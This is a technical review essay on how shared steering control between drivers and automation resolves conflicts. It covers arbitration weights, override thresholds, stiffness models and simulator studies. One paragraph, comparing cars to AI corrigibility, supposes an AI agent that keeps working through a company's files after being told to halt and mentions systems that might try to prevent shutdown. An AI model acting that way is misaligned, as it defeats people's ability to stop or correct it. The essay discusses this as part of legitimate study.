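# How shared-control systems resolve conflict between human input and automated intent

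## What shared control is and how the two parties come into conflict

A driver steers left to avoid a pothole. The car has lane centering, which uses an electric motor to turn the steering wheel and keep the car in the middle of its lane. The software detects that the car is moving away from the middle but does not detect the pothole, so the motor turns the wheel back to the right. For about a second, the driver and the motor push the wheel in opposite directions.

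In shared control, a person and an automatic controller act on the same task at the same time. The usual alternative is traded control, in which the person and the automation take turns having full control. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew the distinction in 1978, in work on undersea robots, and researchers have since applied it to surgical robots, wheelchairs steered by brain signals, and cars. In this literature, the automation's "intent" means only the steering angle or path that the software has computed.

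*A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) proposes a narrower definition, in which both parties must perceive and act together, continuously, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. A lane-departure warning does not qualify because it does not act on the steering. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) reads the definition as also excluding antilock brakes, since no driver could do their job unaided. Other papers use the term loosely, and *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) even swaps the definitions of shared and traded control.

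### Authority, arbitration and override

Authority is how far one party's input determines what the system does. Marcano and colleagues write it as a weight λ between 0 and 1:

u = λ·u_a + (1 − λ)·u_d

Here u_a is the automation's command, u_d is the driver's, and u is the command that reaches the car. If the driver commands 10 degrees left and the automation commands 10 degrees right, a λ of 0.3 gives 4 degrees left. A λ of 0.5 gives zero, so the car goes straight and hits the pothole. Arbitration is the rule or mechanism that sets each party's authority when their inputs differ, which in this notation means choosing λ.

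Such a rule can take traffic into account. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a simulated two-way road on which the driver pulls out to pass a slow truck. The software uses the car's position across the road, its sideways movement, and its distance from a vehicle in the other lane. If that vehicle is near, the limit on the motor's torque (its turning force) rises to as much as 8 newton-metres, roughly the effort of holding up a four-kilogram weight at the rim of a steering wheel, and the motor steers against the driver. If the vehicle is far away, the limit drops and the driver can overtake with little resistance.

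Production cars mostly rely on a blunter method, the override, which is a human input that takes precedence over the automation's command. The override threshold is the force, duration or other measure that an input must exceed to count as an override. In Tesla's Autopilot, for example, turning the wheel firmly enough switches the automatic steering off. Marcano and colleagues therefore class most commercial autopilots as traded control. In such a car, the tug-of-war over the pothole is a brief period of shared control that ends when the driver's torque reaches the threshold.

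*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, a post by steering researchers, argues that all-or-nothing operation, in which the automation is either on or switched off, gives drivers the impression that it can replace them and may encourage misuse. This is an assumption, and the post provides no measurements to support it.

Control can also pass in the other direction. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2019) compared two schemes, one in which the driver took over by pressing a button and one in which the automation took over whenever it predicted a collision.

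### Who must watch the road

How much weight a driver's input deserves depends partly on whether the driver has been watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the three relevant here differ in who must watch the road.

At Level 2 of driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver watches throughout and steps in without waiting for a request. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and the person in the driver's seat may look elsewhere but has to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to watch, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop, though it drives itself only within the area or conditions its makers have specified. Waymo's driverless taxis are the usual example,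 as in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026).

Level 3 is awkward because it lets drivers stop paying attention but can require them to take over at short notice. A mandatory Chinese standard, published on August 4, 2026 and due to take effect in July 2027, will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to the newspaper report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). In the United States, GM plans to introduce "eyes-off" driving on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Much of the industry is staying at Level 2 for now. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes carmakers concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that imitate Level 3 performance. The "plus" is a marketing label, and the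 driver must still watch the road.

The meaning of a tug on the wheel depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to have been following the traffic and may have seen something the sensors missed. At Level 3, the driver may have looked up from a phone half a second ago. At Level 4, there may be no one at the wheel, and any human input comes from a passenger or a remote operator.

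### Steering with and without a shaft

In a conventional car, a shaft and gears connect the steering wheel to the road wheels. When lane centering is on, its motor turns the same mechanism, so the driver feels the motor's torque through the steering wheel, and the car follows the wheel's resulting angle. In this arrangement, called haptic shared control, the driver and the motor both apply torque to one steering wheel, and each is subject to the other's torque. When they steer toward different angles, the torque they apply against each other is called the conflict torque.

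Steer-by-wire removes the shaft connecting the steering wheel to the road wheels. A sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel, a computer works out a command, and a separate motor turns the road wheels. The weighted sum above applies literally only to steer-by-wire, because the computer can blend two steering angles in any proportion before the road wheels move. In a conventional car, the sum is at best an analogy.

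For Marcano and colleagues, the practical difference is who has final authority. With a shaft, the driver has it, given enough force, while steer-by-wire makes it possible for the automation to have it. A shaft guarantees that the driver can resist the automation, but whether the driver can overpower it depends on the motor the manufacturer fits and the limit that software places on that motor. For the overtaking system described above, which acts through the steering wheel, Marcano and colleagues specify a motor able to deliver more than 10 newton-metres so that it can overpower the driver.

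The shaft also lets the driver feel a disagreement. Drivers dislike the sensation, and Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, give having to fight the controller's torque as one reason people reject such systems. Yet Abbink and colleagues require something close to it, saying that each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see where the vehicle goes. A steer-by-wire car meets that requirement only if its designers add a motor to push back at the driver's hands. Without one, a driver who steers left feels nothing unusual and learns of the disagreement from the car's path.

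### Kinds of conflict

Two opposed torques look much the same on a sensor whatever produced them, but the causes differ and so do the sensible responses.

The driver and the automation can conflict because one has detected something the other has missed. The driver may see a pothole that the software has not detected, or radar may pick up a stopped car that a truck hides from the driver. The two can also have different goals, as when the driver wants to take an exit and the lane-centering software is set to hold the current lane. Better sensors would not resolve this conflict, since both may already perceive the road correctly. Even when they share a goal, they may pursue it differently. For example, both may steer around the same obstacle but choose opposite sides, or choose the same side but start a second apart. Finally, the driver may turn the wheel unintentionally, by bumping it with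 a knee or letting the weight of a slack hand drag it to one side.

Amir Ghasemi, an engineer at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and his colleagues have also classified these conflicts. Izadi, Ghasemi and Karimi Shahri (2020), in *Negotiating the Steering Control Authority within Haptic Shared Control Framework*, define four types and conclude that the automation should adjust its steering stiffness to the type of conflict. Stiffness is how hard the motor resists when something turns the wheel away from the motor's target angle. Izadi and Ghasemi (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Conventions in the Design of Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, start from "reverse intent", where driver and automation steer to opposite sides of an obstacle, and add four other forms: one party provides no input, one party provides too much or too little, one party acts too early or too late, or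 an additional input, such as a disturbance from the road, causes the conflict.

Izadi and Ghasemi's 2023 list mostly classifies conflicts by the input at the wheel (its direction, size and timing), while the list above classifies them by cause, so the categories do not always match. A missing input usually comes from a difference in perception. Izadi and Ghasemi trace an input of the wrong size to the same cause, because the parties have judged the obstacle's size or position differently. Bad timing belongs under manner. Reverse intent can belong under manner or goals. In their example both parties want to avoid the same obstacle, so they disagree over manner, but a driver leaving for an exit while the automation holds the lane would also produce steering inputs of opposite sign, because their goals differ. Road disturbance is the category closest to unintended input. The list omits the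 knee and the slack hand, which are more troublesome than a bump in the road because they reach the torque sensor from the driver's side.

The cause of a conflict suggests which party should give way. When the parties perceive the situation differently, the one with the better information should prevail, if anyone can tell which that is. When their goals differ, the party with the right to choose should prevail, and for the choice of an exit that is surely the driver. Accidental input, such as a knee pressing on the wheel, should carry no weight. When the parties differ only in how to reach the same goal, either plan would work, but a compromise between them must be avoided. *Towards Explainable Robots* (Izadi, 2022) gives the example of steering around an obstacle. If the driver and motor apply equal torques in opposite directions, the torques cancel and the car hits the obstacle.

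*Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) simulates a driver and an automated controller steering the same car. When the controller's stiffness was fixed and the two commanded opposite steering directions, the steering angle stayed close to zero. When the controller could reduce its stiffness in response to the disagreement, the wheel moved and the conflict torque fell. The driver was also simulated, and the program gave the controller the driver's intended angle. In a real car, the controller has to estimate that angle, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

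Recognizing a conflict does not determine which way authority should move. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, separate the two questions by defining four modes. Each mode pairs cooperative or uncooperative interaction with a transfer of authority toward the automation ("active safety") or toward the human (which they call, confusingly, "autopilot"). In their simulations, the automation softened its steering when authority was to go to the human and stiffened it when the driver's command was too weak to clear the obstacle. Because an uncooperative driver appears under both directions of transfer, deciding who should yield requires some criterion besides the disagreement itself.

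### The two errors

An arbitration rule can discard an input that the driver intended. It can also let through an input that the driver made by accident, or one that was intended but mistaken, such as a lane change into a car in the blind spot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that overriding the car takes 2 newton-metres of torque on the steering wheel. The driver pulls with 1.5 to avoid a pothole, and on another day a knee knocks the wheel with 2.5. The car wrongly keeps control in the first case and wrongly gives it up in the second. Raising the threshold to 3 would prevent the accidental override but make the pothole harder to avoid, while lowering it to 1 would let the driver steer around the pothole but still let the knee override the car. No torque threshold handles both cases correctly, because the knee pushed harder than the hands. To tell them apart, the car would have to measure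 something else, such as grip or the direction of the driver's gaze.

Izadi describes a similar trade-off in terms of stiffness. Stiff automation protects well against a driver's mistakes, but the driver may not be strong enough to overpower it when the automation is at fault. Soft automation lets the driver correct its faults but gives little protection against the driver's own. Izadi concludes in the dissertation that the automation should vary its stiffness. This is reasonable, but the controller then needs some indication of whether the driver or the automation is mistaken.

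The signs a shared-control system uses to infer a driver's intent can be misleading. In the overtaking system of Marcano and colleagues, the variable labelled "driver intention" is the car's sideways movement relative to its lane. A driver who has dozed off and is drifting over the line produces the same reading as one who is pulling out on purpose. If the other lane is clear for some distance, the rule lowers the motor's torque limit in both cases.

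Published design principles differ on which error is worse. Abbink and colleagues hold that in a conflict the robot should ensure that the human has the time and ability to influence what it does. Marcano and colleagues hold that the vehicle should obey the driver's intention whenever doing so does not lead to an unsafe condition. This second principle relies on the car's software to determine what is unsafe, and the software uses the same sensors that missed the pothole, so it classifies the driver's swerve as unsafe. The first principle also has a weakness, because a driver with every opportunity to influence the car may steer it into a motorcycle.

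An AI agent that people are supposed to be able to stop can make the same two errors. It may keep working through a company's files after being told to halt, or it may carry out an instruction that its user typed by mistake. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, change or shutdown by people and does not work against them. Cars are a useful comparison because their engineers have had to specify the rule for yielding to the driver in newton-metres and seconds, and have then tested it with people at the wheel. The resistance in a car is simpler, though. A lane-centering motor pushes against the driver because its software has computed a different steering angle, and it does nothing to stop the driver from switching it off, whereas theories of corrigibility are largely about systems that might try to prevent shutdown.

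## Driver and motor on one steering wheel

Lane-centering software plans a path along the lane and computes the steering-wheel angle that would keep the car on it. The motor then applies a torque that, like a spring's, grows with the gap between that angle and the wheel's actual angle. The driver feels this torque as a push. If the driver relaxes, the wheel turns to the computed angle, but tensing opposing muscles in the arms stiffens them and holds the wheel closer to where the driver wants it.

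### Two springs on one wheel

Tensed arms also act roughly like a spring, so a short calculation can show where the wheel ends up. Let θ_h be the angle the driver is aiming for, θ_a the angle the software has computed, and θ the wheel's actual angle. K_h and K_a are the stiffnesses of the driver's arms and of the motor, in newton-metres (N·m) per degree. The torque on each side is the stiffness times the distance from the target:

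T_h = K_h·(θ_h − θ)

T_a = K_a·(θ_a − θ)

The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel. Setting T_h + T_a = 0 and solving for θ gives

θ = (K_h·θ_h + K_a·θ_a) / (K_h + K_a)

which is the average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. Putting this θ back into either torque equation gives the size of the conflict torque:

T = K_h·K_a / (K_h + K_a) × |θ_h − θ_a|

Suppose the driver steering around the pothole aims for 10 degrees left (+10°), while the software's target is 10 degrees right (−10°). With invented stiffness values, the wheel settles as follows.

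| Driver's stiffness K_h (N·m per degree) | Motor's stiffness K_a (N·m per degree) | Wheel settles at | Torque on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5° left | 3 N·m |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2° left | 4.8 N·m |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 5° left | 6 N·m |

In the first row the driver's arms are three times as stiff as the motor, yet the wheel turns only half as far as the driver intended. Doubling the motor's stiffness reduces the angle by another three degrees and raises the torque by 60 percent. The driver can recover those three degrees by tensing until the arms are twice as stiff, but this takes 6 N·m, twice the torque in the first row for the same angle. In practice, a driver who sees the car turning too little will also aim further left. Holding the wheel at the full 10 degrees takes 4 N·m against the softer motor and 8 N·m against the stiffer one.

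Researchers call the motor's stiffness, K_a, the level of haptic authority. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, simulated its effect by giving a virtual driver and a controller the same steering movement, with the driver's delayed by five seconds. While the two disagreed, the ratio of their stiffnesses determined whose angle the wheel followed more closely. A driver who stiffened regained control of the angle, but the conflict torque increased. While the two agreed, the motor's stiffness changed neither the angle nor the torques. This matches the formula, in which the conflict torque is zero when θ_h equals θ_a.

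A stiffer motor also protects better against an accidental push. In the model, if a knee knocks the wheel with 2.5 N·m while the driver's hands are slack, a motor with a stiffness of 0.2 lets the wheel turn 12.5 degrees from the computed angle, and one with a stiffness of 0.4 lets it turn about 6 degrees.

The model leaves out the wheel's inertia and the tyres' tendency to straighten the steering. It also puts no limit on the motor's torque, whereas real systems do. United Nations rules require that a driver be able to override such systems with no more than 50 newtons of force.

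Software can also simulate the spring. A motor that tracks its target angle tightly normally cancels the driver's torque as a disturbance. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), in *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, describe how JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems, lets the driver move the wheel against such a motor. The software measures the driver's torque, calculates how far it would turn a virtual steering system held by a spring and a damper, and adds that angle to the automation's command. The motor then tracks the sum. The harder the driver pushes, the further the wheel moves from the computed path, and it returns when the driver lets go. In a test car on a winding road, a driver steered around roadworks for about six seconds while the automation stayed on and pulled gently back toward its path. This is a single recorded manoeuvre from the company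 developing the system, but it shows that the spring can work with the sensors of a mass-produced car.

### Why guidance can improve lane keeping and raise effort

Haptic guidance often helps drivers keep their lane but makes them steer with more force. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarizes a lane-change experiment by Tsoi, Mulder and Abbink (2010) in which drivers with haptic guidance kept their lane better than drivers without it but needed more torque to begin the lane change.

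Both effects follow from the spring. Drivers normally let the car wander from the middle of the lane and correct it when it comes too near a line, a habit known as satisficing, or settling for good enough. A motor that pulls toward the middle reduces the wandering, so measures of lane keeping improve. It also pulls against a driver who is content to be 30 centimeters off center or who wants to cut a corner, and the driver has to supply the opposing torque.

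Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, found that drivers and the controller applied opposing torques about 68 percent of the time on straight stretches of a simulated road. The rate was this high because the controller held the exact center of the lane, and any steering away from it counted as a conflict. Most of these conflicts were trivial. The average conflict torques plotted in the study are all below 0.1 N·m, about what a 50-gram weight would exert at the rim of the wheel. Torque size is therefore a better measure than frequency of how much a driver has to fight the controller.

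### Fitting the controller to the driver

If conflict comes from a mismatch between the controller's path and the driver's, making the controller steer like the driver should reduce it. Boink, van Paassen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested this in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control* (2014). They tuned a look-ahead controller, which steers according to where the car will be a moment later, to match each driver as closely as possible. The controller's steering angles came closer to the driver's, but steering torques did not fall by any relevant amount. Differences in timing and lane position remained, and the researchers concluded that such controllers need a more realistic model of how people drive.

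A later Delft experiment, reported in Gómez Mena's *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering* (2024), tested a controller that kept adjusting during the drive. Sixteen people steered at constant speed while visibility changed. The controller estimated how far ahead each driver was looking and set its own look-ahead time to match. That time settled at an average of 1.01 seconds in good visibility and 0.46 seconds in poor visibility. The adaptive controller reduced effort and conflict compared with one fixed at the poor-visibility setting, and drivers liked it better. But a controller fixed at the good-visibility setting ranked higher overall than the adaptive one.

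When visibility dropped during a drive, half the drivers followed the controller's guidance, and the controller kept its good-visibility setting. It was adapting to steering that it had helped produce. A driver may comply because the guidance is good or because resisting is tiresome, and the controller receives much the same signal either way, so a lack of resistance is weak evidence that the driver agrees. Keeping the setting was probably harmless here, since its longer look-ahead was better anyway.

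### Guiding the driver into a curve

Even when the controller aims for the same path as the driver, its designer must decide when the motor should apply torque. A feedback-only controller applies torque once the car has left, or is about to leave, the intended path. A feedforward controller applies the torque that the coming curve requires, whether or not the car has strayed. Scholtens and colleagues compare the feedback controller to a teacher who corrects every small deviation and the feedforward controller to one who shows the way.

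They tested the difference with the Four-Design-Choice Architecture, a Delft scheme that separates four settings which older controllers had bundled together:

- the reference path, modelled on how people drive;
- the strength of the feedback torque that corrects departures from that path;
- the level of haptic support, which is the share of the feedforward steering torque that the motor supplies;
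- the level of haptic authority, the spring stiffness described above.

Sixteen drivers aged 23 to 28 first drove a simulated road by hand, at a fixed 24 metres per second (86 km/h), through ten curves. Scholtens and colleagues fitted a driver model to the group's average path and used it as the reference. On a second day the same people drove with the new controller, with an older one that corrected the car's predicted distance from the road's center line, and with no help. The new controller had no added stiffness, so the experiment did not test the effect of the level of haptic authority.

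Conflicts, defined as moments when driver and motor pushed in opposite directions, were 2.3 times less frequent with the new controller than with the old one. Drivers' torque was 3.2 times lower than with the old controller and 2.8 times lower than with no help. The old controller had made drivers push harder in right-hand curves than they did unaided. Since both controllers applied similar amounts of feedback torque, Scholtens and colleagues credit the feedforward torque and the more humanlike path. But the experiment changed both at once, and the reference came from the same drivers who tested it. Despite the much lower effort, drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying.

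Conflicts were more common in right-hand curves, even though the modelled path fitted the drivers' real average to within 4 centimetres there and only to within 17 in left-hand curves. In left-hand curves, the less accurate path happened to cut the corner slightly at the start, as the drivers liked to do. They accepted that first push and then followed the controller along a path they would not have chosen. Scholtens and colleagues conclude that agreement on the initial direction matters more than copying the driver's path exactly. This would also help to explain why Boink and colleagues gained so little by matching angles.

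*Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment that varied the level of haptic support. Torque conflict fell by 70 percent and steering effort by 81 percent, and acceptance rose with the level of support up to a value of 1. Unlike in the earlier experiment, drivers clearly preferred the controller that reduced their effort.

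At a value of 1, though, the motor supplies all the feedforward torque, and Zwaan notes that without disturbances such a car would follow the reference path by itself. Zwaan therefore used 80 percent to keep the driver actively steering. Part of the fall in conflict may reflect that the driver had less steering to do. Drivers like the setting that leaves them the least to do best, although haptic shared control is supposed to prevent the inattention that comes with automation.

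### Stiffening the wheel near the edge of the lane

The remaining setting, the stiffness, need not be constant. Some designs vary it with the driver's grip. Zwaan varied it with the time to lane crossing, an estimate of how many seconds remain before the car crosses a line if it continues roughly as it is going. With more than two seconds left, the stiffness stayed at 0.0085 N·m per degree, the natural stiffness of the simulated car's steering. It then rose smoothly as the time t ran out:

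K_a = 0.0085 + 0.017 × [1 + cos((t + 2)·π/4)], for t between 0 and 2 seconds

The formula gives about 0.0135 at one second and 0.0255 at the line, three times the starting value. Drivers in the pilot had begun to complain above that level. The stiffness stops rising beyond the line because a driver may be leaving the lane for a good reason that the software does not recognize. These values are far below the invented ones in the table, so the conflicts in the experiment were much gentler.

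Fourteen current and former Delft students drove a road whose lane width alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres. Each drove without help, with a motor that was always soft, with one that was always stiff, and with two adaptive versions. One adaptive version stiffened the wheel in both directions when a lane line was near. The other stiffened it only against steering toward that line and did not resist steering back to the middle.

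The constantly stiff motor produced the largest conflict torques on straights and in wide curves. In wide curves, drivers were in conflict with it 30 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the other controllers. Both adaptive versions kept conflict torque about as low as the soft motor did. Zwaan measured safety by the lowest tenth of times to lane crossing. On this measure, all four controllers improved on unaided driving but hardly differed from one another, except in narrow curves, where the adaptive version that stiffened both ways did better than the soft motor.

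Zwaan and colleagues correctly report that the adaptive controllers matched the stiff controller's safety margins with less conflict. But the soft one did almost as well on both counts, so the experiment gives little reason to stiffen the wheel at all. The clearest advantage of the adaptive controllers over the soft one was that drivers reversed steering direction less often on narrow roads.

The result was weak partly because the adaptive motors seldom became stiff. Zwaan had assumed that drivers would hold their course about three and a half times more steadily than they did, so the software overestimated the time remaining. Even on narrow straights, the version that stiffened in both directions averaged only 0.0117 N·m per degree, less than half the maximum. The one-way version averaged about 10 percent less, and Zwaan found no difference in how people drove with the two. The experiment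 barely tested the idea of blocking only the dangerous direction, which is still attractive because it would let a driver steer back to safety without a struggle.

Drivers' comments fell into two groups. Some disliked the reference path, and disliked it more when the motor was stiff. Others were comfortable with the path and preferred the stiff motor. The spring formula predicts this, because stiffness multiplies any existing disagreement between driver and motor but has no effect when they agree.

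### Returning the wheel gradually or all at once

In the cases so far, the driver was already steering. A harder case is when someone who has been doing something else must take over from an automated car. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, compared two ways of returning control. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator at 100 km/h, playing *Angry Birds* on a screen beside them, until a stationary vehicle appeared ahead and the car alerted them five or seven seconds before they would reach it. With traded control, braking or applying more than 2 N·m of torque to the wheel switched the automation off at once. With haptic shared control, the same inputs only weakened the automation, and the motor kept helping the driver change lanes.

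With the motor's help, drivers' paths varied less, their sideways acceleration was lower, and they steered clear of a collision course earlier. But they passed closer to the stationary vehicle, and conflict torque was higher when they had only five seconds' warning. Van Dintel offers a plausible explanation. The motor always guided a four-second lane change, but drivers with five seconds' warning took about two to react, which left them three. The guided path was therefore too shallow in these urgent cases. The motor was still guiding the car through the lane change as it passed the stationary vehicle, and drivers had to push against the motor to move over faster.

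Four drives with traded control and one with haptic shared control ended in a collision. These numbers are too small to compare, and traded control had more short-notice takeovers (195 compared with 150) because a logging error gave drivers five seconds instead of seven in 45 of the 150 traded-control takeovers meant to be less urgent. For the statistical tests, van Dintel replaced each collision with the average of the same driver's other runs, which removed the worst outcomes from the safety measures. Participants rated the two methods about equally.

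Designers choose how hard a driver must push to override the automation under traded control, and experiments differ widely. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.2 N·m, a tenth of van Dintel's, and returned control to the automation gradually once the driver had pushed less than that for a second. Their 24 drivers overtook a series of slower vehicles on a simulated two-way road, four times with this form of traded control and four times with haptic shared control. On every automated drive, the software steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

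The more the driver's torque and the motor's conflicted, the less drivers agreed afterwards that the car had understood their intentions. Drivers commented that resistance to their steering reduced their feeling of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted strengthened it. George and colleagues call these findings preliminary because the group was small and uniform. The correlation is also ambiguous, because a car heading for a motorcyclist both provokes conflict torque and gives the driver good reason to feel misunderstood. Drivers may therefore have been judging the car's path as much as the motor's resistance.

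### Blending angles in steer-by-wire

Steer-by-wire can settle a disagreement without any contest of torques. Writing the driver's weight as α, the weighted sum from the previous section becomes

u = α·u_h + (1 − α)·u_a

where u_h is the driver's command and u_a the automation's. This is the spring equation again, with α in place of K_h/(K_h + K_a). The difference lies in who controls the weight. With a shaft, drivers can increase their own share by tensing their arms. In a blended system the software sets α, and a driver who wants more effect has to turn the wheel further.

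The driver may have to turn the wheel much further. Suppose α is 0.3, the automation commands −10 degrees and the driver needs +10. Then 10 = 0.3·u_h − 7, so the driver has to turn the wheel to about 57 degrees.

In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) studied blending in a computer simulation with no human participants. Their simulated driver knows exactly how the software will blend the two commands and plans one second ahead, choosing the steering that best balances staying on the desired path against effort. When driver and automation wanted the same path, giving the automation more authority reduced the driver's effort and kept the car closer to that path. When the driver wanted to avoid an obstacle that the automation had not detected, giving the automation more authority made the driver steer harder and still follow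 the intended path less closely, because the automation kept steering the car back. If the driver has no authority, the simulated driver stops steering, since steering takes effort and changes nothing.

No fixed weight suits both situations, so Li and colleagues made the software change the weight. It predicts what the driver would do if driver and software agreed, and compares this with what the driver actually does. When the difference averages at least 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) over the past second, the driver's weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.7. A higher threshold would delay the switch, but a lower one would cause false switches. In the simulation, the software detected the driver's change of intention after one second, or 20 metres at the simulated speed.

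Li and colleagues list as a drawback the sudden drop in the driver's steering input just after the switch. In the earlier example, the driver needs 57 degrees to get 10 at a weight of 0.3, but only about 19 at 0.7. The simulated driver receives the new weight immediately and eases off. A real driver wouldn't know the new weight, and if they kept the wheel at 57 degrees, the car would steer at about 37 degrees instead of 10. A driver struggling to get around an obstacle could therefore swerve violently just as the software yielded control. Li and colleagues suggest shifting the weights smoothly, which would make the change less abrupt but leave the driver with too little authority for longer.

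Experiments on changing authority have begun to move out of the simulator. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* describes tests in a real vehicle, with human drivers and a controller that adjusts its weights to move between power-assisted manual steering, shared control and full automation. A driver-monitoring system triggers the change, so the software does not have to infer a disagreement from a second of steering. However, a driver whom the system wrongly classes as inattentive could lose authority while steering correctly.

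## Simulator tests with obstacles that one party cannot see

To test whether a scheme lets the better-informed party prevail, an experimenter has to know which party has detected each obstacle. A simulator makes that easy, because the experimenter can leave an obstacle off the driver's screen or out of the software's data. Bhardwaj and colleagues did both in *Who's the Boss?*, which compares takeovers by the driver with takeovers by the automation.

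### Ten obstacles a run

Eleven people steered a simulated military truck along a winding track at a fixed 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Ten cylinders, each two metres wide, stood on the centerline, 40 to 50 metres apart. The drivers had to stay as close to that line as they could without hitting anything. A cylinder normally appeared on the screen when it was 40 metres ahead, or about four seconds away. On every run, two of the ten never appeared on the screen, and the automation never received the positions of two others. Both the driver and the automation could detect the remaining six. The drivers knew these numbers but not which cylinders were which.

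Each driver made three runs with each of three schemes. In Autopilot (not Tesla's product), the automation steered and the driver supervised, using a red button on the wheel to switch the automation off and on. In Active Safety, the driver steered until the software predicted a collision. The motor then forcibly turned the wheel and released it once the car was past the obstacle. The motor was more than a third stiffer than in the other two schemes so that it could overpower the driver's hands. In Haptic Shared Control, the driver kept both hands on the wheel and the motor applied torque throughout.

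| Scheme | Detectable by both | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

When driving alone, the people and the automation each hit every obstacle hidden from them and no others, so each had a collision rate of 20 percent. All three schemes had far lower collision rates.

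Half of the 38 collisions happened under Active Safety with an obstacle hidden from the driver. For those obstacles, Active Safety was significantly worse than either alternative. Across all obstacles, the control scheme had no significant effect on collisions (p = 0.398), and Haptic Shared Control had only four fewer collisions than Autopilot. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that Haptic Shared Control performed best overall, but their evidence for preferring it to Autopilot is mainly that drivers turned earlier and swung less wide, and both differences were barely significant.

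Sharing control also caused some collisions that neither party had alone. With the three schemes, drivers hit nine (1.5 percent) of the 594 obstacles that both parties could detect. The same people driving alone hit none of their 264 visible obstacles, when at that rate they would have hit about four. The automation alone also hit none, but this is weaker evidence because it covers only 24 such obstacles.

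### Why drivers defeated correct swerves

In Active Safety, drivers who could not see an obstacle often resisted when the motor turned the wheel to avoid it. Some held their course and hit the obstacle, and others gave way so late that they barely missed it. The obstacles stood on the line drivers had to follow, so a driver who resisted was steering straight at one. Even the compromise that the spring model predicts, half a swerve, could end in a collision.

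All of these swerves were correct. The software sometimes missed an obstacle but never detected one that wasn't there, and the drivers had been told that it would detect obstacles they could not see. A wheel that turned by itself was therefore good evidence of a hidden obstacle, yet 29 percent of these encounters ended in a collision. Drivers on a real road who had not been told this would probably resist more.

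Motor strength does not explain the result, because the two schemes with the weaker motor did much better. In Autopilot, the automation was already steering when it reached the hidden obstacle, and the drivers let it continue. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that both Autopilot and Active Safety perform worst when the party in charge of steering cannot detect the obstacle.

For Autopilot, this weakness affected timing more than collisions. When both parties could detect an obstacle, the car was a metre off the centerline 11.6 metres before reaching it. When only the driver could, that distance fell to 8.3 metres, a delay of a third of a second. Drivers needed time to realize that the automation had missed the obstacle and to press the button. Haptic Shared Control had a similar but smaller delay, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to drivers relying too much on the automation and perhaps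 to an overly stiff motor. The Autopilot delay mattered little at 36 km/h, but at 120 km/h a car travels 11 metres in a third of a second.

Failures were also common in the experiment. Four in ten obstacles were hidden from either the driver or the automation, so drivers expected trouble. They might be much less ready for a failure that happens once a year.

### When the automation swerves for no reason

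Disconnecting the steering wheel during a swerve would solve the problem of driver resistance if the automation were always right. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested disconnection in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, and included swerves that were wrong. Forty-eight people drove a simulated car at 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, deer or vehicle came in from the right and stopped in full view in the lane, about one second ahead, and the automation steered around it to the left.

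For a third of the drivers, turning the steering wheel had no effect on the simulated car during the swerve, as is possible in a steer-by-wire car, though they still felt the motor turn the wheel. The others shared the wheel with a motor that was either stiff (0.32 N·m per degree) or soft (0.10). After eight correct swerves, the automation failed once for each driver. For half of them it swerved into oncoming traffic when their own lane was clear, and for the other half it did not swerve around an obstacle.

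| Steering during the swerve | Collisions, correct swerve | Collisions, false swerve | Collisions, no swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Stiff motor | 6 of 128 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Soft motor | 29 of 128 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

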